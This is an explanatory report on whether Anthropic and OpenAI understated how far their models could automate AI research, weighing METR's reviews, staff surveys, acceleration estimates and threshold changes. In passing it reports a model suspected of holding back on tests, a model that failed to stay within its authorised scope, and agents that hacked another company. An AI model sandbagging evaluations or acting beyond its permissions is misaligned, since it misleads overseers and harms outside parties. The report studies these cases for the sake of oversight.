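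Two of METR's objections concerned the argument rather than the survey. Anthropic had assumed that if a model couldn't automate AI research, it couldn't automate dangerous research in other fields either. METR thought this likely but wanted evidence. It also pointed out that the danger could arise without full automation. If AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the research direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

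METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It came to agree because of its own testing of Opus 4.6 and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR still considered the outside evidence necessary.

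Much of that outside evidence, including months of uneventful public use, didn't exist when Anthropic made its decision in early February. METR's agreement therefore supports the verdict but not the way Anthropic reached it, and Anthropic was partly lucky that later events bore the verdict out. Public use can't provide the same reassurance about a model that never leaves the company.

### The terms of the review

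METR began its official review on 6 March, a month after the release of Opus 4.6, so the review couldn't have delayed or changed the original decision. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions. One assessed the Risk Report as it stood, and the other left out two criticisms because it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections, including one about the respondent who hadn't answered.

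A non-disclosure agreement between METR and Anthropic allowed Anthropic to check the review before publication and remove sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR would have been free to disclose any redactions. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR wants to drop this general veto in future reviews.

A veto can distort what the public learns even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who hopes to publish may soften a draft. One partial safeguard in this case was that Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly at any time that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR did publish serious criticism, including the finding that Anthropic had misreported its main piece of evidence.

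### Mythos Preview and the pace of progress

By April 2026 Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A forum thread started by andsoitis quotes the conclusion of its system card, in which Anthropic again found the model below the threshold but held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". The main reason was now that staff had used the model extensively day to day and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers and engineers, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic admitted that with such a judgment it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" to outsiders, because the model did so well on tasks defined clearly enough to serve as tests.

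Anthropic still ran the older kinds of assessment. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the card, one of 18 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and the model scored too high on the automated research tasks for them to rule anything out. To make its staff's experience more concrete, Anthropic also included three excerpts that show the model falling short of its researchers and engineers, along with an account of its attempts to fix such problems. The excerpts help readers understand what the model gets wrong, but Anthropic selected them, and three failures can't show how often the model succeeds.

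The card also introduced a measure of the pace of progress. Anthropic keeps its own version of an index, created by the research organisation Epoch AI, that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic fits a straight line to its best models' scores over time and checks whether newer models score above it. According to figures quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the line rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it. At that rate, the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend.

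Anthropic measured acceleration by dividing the new slope by the old one. The card's summary gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3 for this ratio. Most of that range lies above the threshold, which is a doubling.

The ratio depends heavily on where the new slope starts, and there is no obvious right starting point. As a simplified example, suppose that the company's models were exactly on the old line until three months before Mythos Preview. The line would have risen by 3.4 points in that time, and the model gained another 5.8, for a total of 9.2 points in three months. This is 2.7 times the old rate, which is more than a doubling. If the new slope starts six months before the model, the gain is 12.6 points in six months, which is 1.85 times the old rate and less than a doubling.

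Anthropic's verdict didn't depend on this choice, because the threshold counts an acceleration only if AI is a likely cause, and Anthropic attributed the faster progress to human research. That explanation could well be right, since a single good idea or a much larger training run can lift one model above the trend. But it made the verdict depend on what had happened inside the company instead of on benchmark scores, which outsiders could partly check. Only Anthropic could know which ideas had led to the improvement and how much its models had helped people find and test them.

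The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, offered some support for Anthropic's reading because it was only about one point above the old line, which is within the margin of error. The commenter who quoted these figures inferred that Mythos Preview hadn't accelerated research enough to improve the Opus models. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it didn't advance the company's frontier. Staff may also have done much of the work on Opus 4.7 before they could make full use of Mythos Preview.

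A productivity figure in the same card caused more confusion. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked what Anthropic had meant by an apparent fourfold gain and whether this was the company's official view. Taken literally, the figure would mean that having the model was as good as having every technical employee do four hours' work in one. Redwood Research doubted the gain was this large, and would have expected powerful AI much sooner if it were.

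In Cotra's rough model, labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine to double the pace of progress, so a true fourfold gain would put the company at the bottom of that range. It would also have exceeded the 3× limit in Anthropic's rule for Opus 4.5, though the figures may not be comparable. If staff were instead describing how much faster they finished the tasks they gave to the model, the overall gain would be much smaller, because people give a model the tasks it does best. Anthropic's verdict would then be easier to believe, but the figure wouldn't be much use as a measure of acceleration.

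*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports another result that made a clear verdict harder. Mythos Preview completed two of the three research tasks that Anthropic thought would take a human expert more than 40 hours. In 2025, Anthropic had argued that its models could do short, well-defined tasks but would struggle with longer ones. These tasks were long, but they were still well defined, and that remained the main difference between the tests and a researcher's job.

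### Opus 5 and a chain of comparisons

Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 5 on the same two grounds as for Mythos 5, its previous frontier model. It hadn't seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and the model wasn't close to replacing its research staff. The second ground carried more weight and was again based on daily use before release. Anthropic didn't say how many people had used the model, for how long, or for what kinds of work.

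Unlike the system card for Mythos Preview, this one had no section on a staff survey. METR could find mistakes in the Opus 4.6 survey because it had a fixed question, a list of possible answers and a count of how many people chose each. A general statement about what staff have experienced gives a reviewer nothing comparable to examine. Dropping a flawed survey may be reasonable if the alternative is better, but this replacement was harder to criticise mainly because Anthropic published less of it.

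Opus 5 was still below the expert score on two of the automated tests, forecasting and writing a compiler. Anthropic could have cited these results as evidence that the model was below the threshold, but to its credit, it stated that the tests no longer provided such evidence.

Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the capability index, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. This was nominally the highest score Anthropic had measured, but it was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. The interval's width of 9.3 points equals about eight months of progress at the rate before Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks, so it reflects how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks. It does not indicate whether the benchmarks measure the ability to do research.

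Anthropic left Opus 5 out of its calculation of the pace of progress because it didn't consider the model frontier. The omission probably didn't make progress look slower than it was, although it looks odd given that Opus 5 had the highest score. Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Mythos 5 and scored only 0.8 points more, a smaller gain than the old trend would have produced in that time, so including it would have flattened the recent slope. However, it was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, and Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence wasn't conclusive.

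The remaining evidence consisted of internal measures of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. These combine direct estimates of productivity with data on staff output and how staff use the models. Anthropic publishes only part of this evidence, for competitive reasons. It judged that AI was meaningfully speeding up work, especially well-defined engineering tasks, but helping less with research judgement, and that the overall pace had not doubled. It also saw no jump in these measures when staff started using Opus 5. Anthropic argued that more staff would have adopted Opus 5 if it were much better at research than Mythos 5.

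That is a good argument that Opus 5 added little to what Mythos 5 could already do, but it doesn't show how far either model was from the threshold. If Mythos 5 had already doubled the pace of research, Opus 5 could have maintained that pace without causing a further jump. The verdict on Opus 5 relied partly on the verdict on Mythos 5, which rested on the same two grounds. Anthropic had also used the same methods for Mythos Preview, when it was less confident in its verdict than it had ever been. Comparing each new model with the previous one can miss a threshold that the company crosses gradually over several models.

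The margin may have been small, since METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models were already over the threshold. In November, after a year of verdicts on individual models, Anthropic declared that the company as a whole had met the threshold.

### OpenAI's proxies and its research intern

OpenAI has faced a similar measurement problem. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model below its High level for AI self-improvement, which describes a model as useful as giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. It also judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on proxy tests and the opinions of internal experts. The Midas Project disputed the judgment about autonomy.

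Anthropic's experience suggests a weakness in the evidence on both sides of that dispute. The Midas Project cited benchmarks for autonomous work, but a model can do very well on those and still fail at a week of ambiguous work. OpenAI's proxies may miss what a model can do with better tools.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern. This doesn't by itself mean that a model has reached High, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer and usually needs more supervision. But a company can run thousands of copies of an AI intern at once, day and night, and together they could be worth more to a researcher than one experienced engineer. OpenAI defines High by what an assistant would be worth to each researcher, so it would need to measure how much the intern helps its staff, and not just whether it can complete an intern's tasks.

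The claim is also a useful check on the company's later verdicts. OpenAI would have difficulty justifying a safety assessment that treats the system as a minor coding aid if it describes the same system to the public as a working member of its research staff. An evaluator could ask for the evidence behind the claim, such as which tasks the intern completed and how often a person had to step in, and compare it with the evidence behind the verdict on the same model.

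### The verdicts compared

| Model | Date | Verdict | Decisive evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Below | Survey of 18 staff, mostly heavy users, and staff impressions; automated tests roughly at their limits | None cited for this verdict |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Below, in a "gray zone" | Survey of 16 staff, after follow-up with five | METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low |
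| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Below High | Proxy tests and internal experts, for the related judgement on long-range autonomy | None cited; The Midas Project disputed the judgement on autonomy |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | Below, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Daily use by staff; faster progress attributed to human research | External testing, which Anthropic reported in the system card |
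| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Below | No sustained doubling due to AI; not close to replacing research staff | METR later thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July were over the threshold |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Below | The same two grounds, based mainly on daily use | None cited for this verdict |
| Anthropic as a company | November 2026 | Threshold met | Overall rate of progress and expected future models | METR had found a rough doubling of pace, driven mostly by AI; Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

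## Is there evidence that developers have understated?

No public evidence shows that a developer has deliberately understated how far its models can automate AI research. The closest case is Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which gave the public a more reassuring account of the company's acceleration than its private figures supported.

If developers were acting on an incentive to understate their models' capabilities, they would probably be slower to declare that a model had crossed a threshold when doing so triggered burdensome requirements. They would also probably redefine thresholds to make them harder to reach as their models approached them. Outsiders with good access would rate the models as more capable than the developers did, and some employees would report pressure to conclude that a model was below a threshold. An honest developer could also show several of these signs,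 so they are evidence of understatement only if a dishonest developer would show them more often.

### Did the cheap thresholds come first?

Developers treated models as having reached thresholds in biology and cybersecurity well before any in AI research. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its ASL-3 protections against theft and misuse without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that the company decided that July to treat its new web-browsing agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

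The first declarations that a model had met an AI research threshold came in November 2026. Anthropic made one on November 10, and OpenAI followed on November 17 with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In the card, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to reach High for AI self-improvement.

| Developer and model | Date | Threshold | Verdict | Were the safeguards ready? |
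|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3, for weapons of mass destruction | Treated as reached | Yes, under a security standard that Anthropic had narrowed that month |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as reached | OpenAI activated them for the launch |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Treated as reached | Disputed |
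| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | August–September 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Couldn't rule it out, then reached | Not for all work at first |
| Anthropic as a company | November 2026 | AI research automation | Met, based on expected models and overall pace | Partly |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High, AI self-improvement | Reached | Probably, since the model also needed safeguards for Critical cybersecurity |

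OpenAI and Anthropic each declared that a model had crossed a research threshold when the consequences for the company had become fairly minor. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires tighter security, which the company already needed for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Anthropic's threshold no longer triggers an automatic delay, and the company had already finished some of the required work. This timing could mean that developers wait to declare a crossing until the consequences are minor, but it could also mean that the companies prepared in time.

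GPT-6 Astra is the main counterexample. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level and had paused those parts of its work on the model that didn't meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level. So OpenAI accepted a rating that went against its commercial interest within weeks, before all its safeguards were in place. But a low rating would have been hard to defend, because OpenAI's agents had just hacked Hugging Face and outsiders can test a model's hacking ability far more easily than its effect on a company's research.

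OpenAI took longer to reach a High verdict on research. In September it announced an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that agents were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour. OpenAI gave the High verdict about ten weeks later, and only for a newer model. The two announcements are compatible, because a day of an agent's effort may be worth much less than a day of an engineer's. The phrase "externally released" also leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached High earlier.

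### Different burdens of proof

The two companies treated several biology and cyber thresholds as reached because they couldn't rule them out, but Anthropic didn't do this for AI research. In February 2026 it could no longer cleanly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold, yet it still judged the model to be below it. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that even a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold should count as crossing it. He also quotes Peter Barnett of the research institute MIRI, who thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required a temporary halt. thezvi nevertheless found it reasonable to say the model was close to the threshold but not over it.

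Anthropic may have found precaution easier in biology, where it could add filters to a released product. But its reluctance extended beyond AI research to the higher biology threshold. In one trial in the Opus 4.6 card, people with the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as people without it, and the automated tests no longer helped rule out the higher threshold. Anthropic still placed the model below it, partly because experts didn't broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again accepted the lower biology threshold and rejected the higher one.

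Anthropic accepted that it had crossed the less demanding thresholds but held off on declaring the more demanding ones. A more demanding threshold usually brings heavier obligations, which gives a developer a reason to understate, but it is usually also harder to reach, so an honest developer would declare it later too. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is understating, and that this pattern has a 95% chance of appearing if it is and an 80% chance if it isn't. Seeing the pattern should raise the observer's estimate only to about 23%.

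### Did definitions loosen as models got closer?

Several of Anthropic's changes to its policy came shortly before or after a difficult verdict. The company's policy page and changelogs disclose them:

- In October 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one round of tests three days late, and doubled the permitted interval between rounds to six months. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
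- On 14 May 2025, days before it activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop.
- On 24 February 2026 it dropped the lower research threshold, two weeks after saying that ruling it out had become increasingly difficult.
- On 26 May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, two weeks before it judged Mythos 5 to be below it.
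- On 8 July 2026 it revised the research threshold, a week before the date at which METR thinks its models may already have been over it.

Companies now release models so often that almost any edit to a threshold's definition will fall near a verdict on a new model, so suspicious-looking timing is weak evidence of understatement. If a company released a model every six weeks, a third of randomly timed edits would come in the two weeks before a release. People also tend to discover that a definition is ambiguous when they first apply it to a borderline case.

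Not every change helped Anthropic. The May 2026 summary doesn't indicate whether the new weapons threshold was higher or lower. In November the company declared a threshold crossed on the basis of an expected doubling, when it could have waited for more data. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that around the same time the company was considering another revision to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

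Applying the old definition to later models is one way to tell whether the new one made a difference. In April, 17 of 18 staff surveyed still thought Mythos Preview couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, so the model would probably have been below the threshold Anthropic dropped in February. Anthropic didn't publish a similar survey for Opus 5, which makes the comparison much harder for later models.

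OpenAI has made at least one smaller change, according to thezvi. On the day it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it softened its self-improvement section to describe a development that might happen someday instead of one that was coming. He thought this made little difference, and the verdict stayed the same.

### What Anthropic told the public in August

The August Risk Report is the best evidence of understatement because an outsider could compare what Anthropic published with what it knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions differ. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI gave a substantial speed-up, but less than a doubling. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of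 2 overall".

Using the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

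The public version left out that the estimate, 1.97, was just below the threshold of 2, so readers could easily have thought that Anthropic had a comfortable margin. If an estimate of 1.97 is typically off by 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. The chance would be lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, but still far from negligible.

This meets the definition of understatement, since Anthropic's published account put its acceleration lower than its evidence supported. It doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. Anthropic had competitive reasons to keep details private, and it gave the full version to a reviewer that it knew might disagree. But a rounded estimate would hardly have helped its rivals. In November METR published a figure of 1.9 for the growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, which Anthropic could have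 redacted.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about whether those models had crossed what METR calls an "early warning threshold". Such a threshold is supposed to take effect before the danger is high, so low risk isn't a good reason to be vague about how close the company is to it.

### Outsiders who disagree in both directions

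Anthropic's later assessments changed quickly. The Opus 5.5 card of 22 September described the model as "far from substituting" for research staff and reported no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. Seven weeks later, the company declared that the threshold had been met.

Part of the explanation may be that assessments of released models leave out the company's best ones. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 in a recent system card to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. A developer can therefore describe each released model accurately while the public's knowledge of its research is out of date.

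After reading METR's November assessment, Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. But other outsiders had expected less acceleration than the company reported, and if they were right, Anthropic was exaggerating. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. A forum thread started by wunan quotes a critic who suspected that the productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported for an earlier model were inflated.

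Outside testers have disagreed about OpenAI's models too. OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tasks, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. SecureBio's results were mixed, and two experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. thezvi suspects the model recognised that it was being tested and held back. If so, the model itself would have understated its abilities, and the developer might report the low scores in good faith.

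Outside evaluators have often had too little time to reach a firm conclusion. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, didn't have enough time for a formal assessment. Their agreement or silence is therefore weak evidence of whether the developer's verdict was right.

### Perhaps the models really were below the threshold

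There is good independent evidence that models couldn't replace a whole research staff in mid-2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic's best internal models may have done better. Still, the results match the strong engineering and weak research judgement that Anthropic's staff described.

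Developers' own data suggest the same. By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. At OpenAI, agents rarely did high-level planning. A September paper by more than 20 researchers only tentatively projected that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

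These findings concern whether AI can replace researchers. On the pace of progress, the other way to meet Anthropic's threshold, the evidence is closer. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez. With the pace at 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI multiplied it by

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6.

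On these figures, even in October the company was progressing less than twice as fast as it would have without AI. That would make Anthropic's earlier "below" verdicts easier to defend, and would explain why it relied on expected future models in November. But METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the true multiple could be above or below 2.

Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5. In Cotra's rough model, a true twelvefold gain in labour would more than double the pace of progress. Since the measured pace hadn't clearly doubled, the staff were probably overestimating, or describing only the tasks that AI does well. A company could therefore rely on benchmark trends instead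 of these estimates without understating anything.

### Do costly decisions show candour?

OpenAI has accepted real disadvantages for the sake of safety. In August it paused some training for two weeks, and its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

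These decisions are evidence against the idea that OpenAI will always choose revenue over caution. They are weaker evidence about how it judges its models' capabilities, because it made them mostly in response to models misbehaving. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and continuing as before could have harmed OpenAI more than a pause. OpenAI also released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it could tolerate the delay.

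Anthropic's sabotage reports involved less outside pressure. The company published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before it promised similar reports for future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the pilot. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 to be below the research threshold, but its *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model followed the standard for models above it. METR (2026) found that this report generally represented its evidence clearly.

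Writing such a report costs a developer much less than delaying a model, so it is only limited evidence that the developer would accept the larger cost. The report also still relies partly on an assessment of the model's capabilities. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was safe partly because it was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals and had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. If the company had underestimated the model, this argument would have been weaker too.

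Anthropic's November declaration had potentially worse consequences for the company, but the company made it in a document for investors. Zinner traces how the wording changed over three filings. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

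A company has reason to be more candid in a prospectus than in a system card, because it can be sued for misleading investors and because some investors may welcome news of faster research. The simpler explanation is that the evidence had changed, particularly as METR published its assessment on 5 November.

### What insiders and regulators have reported

As of early December 2026, no publicly known whistleblower report or former employee's account shows that a developer ordered or knowingly published a false "below" verdict. The closest insider evidence is Anthropic's follow-up with staff who gave high answers about Opus 4.6, but METR saw no reason to think the follow-up involved strong pressure. Most of the relevant Anthropic researchers leaned towards thinking the July models were below the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a verdict imposed on unwilling staff.

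Some employees have left with serious warnings. NDTV reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic before his shares vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the shares makes his concern more credible, but a warning about AI's dangers isn't an allegation that the company falsified an assessment.

Regulators haven't established that developers understated their models' capabilities either. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, but it has not announced any findings about their capability assessments. California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the company's control of its agents, and The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex remains unproven.

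Evidence of this kind may become easier to find. In February 2026 Anthropic gave employees more ways to report suspected breaches of its policy, including informal inquiries. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company let in its first embedded assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research, under protocols that cover discussions with employees.

No case of understatement has been exposed so far, but that is only mildly reassuring because internal records can take years to come out. Boeing's settlement came more than four years after its pilot's private admission. Anthropic's first verdict to rely on a staff survey was barely a year old in December 2026.
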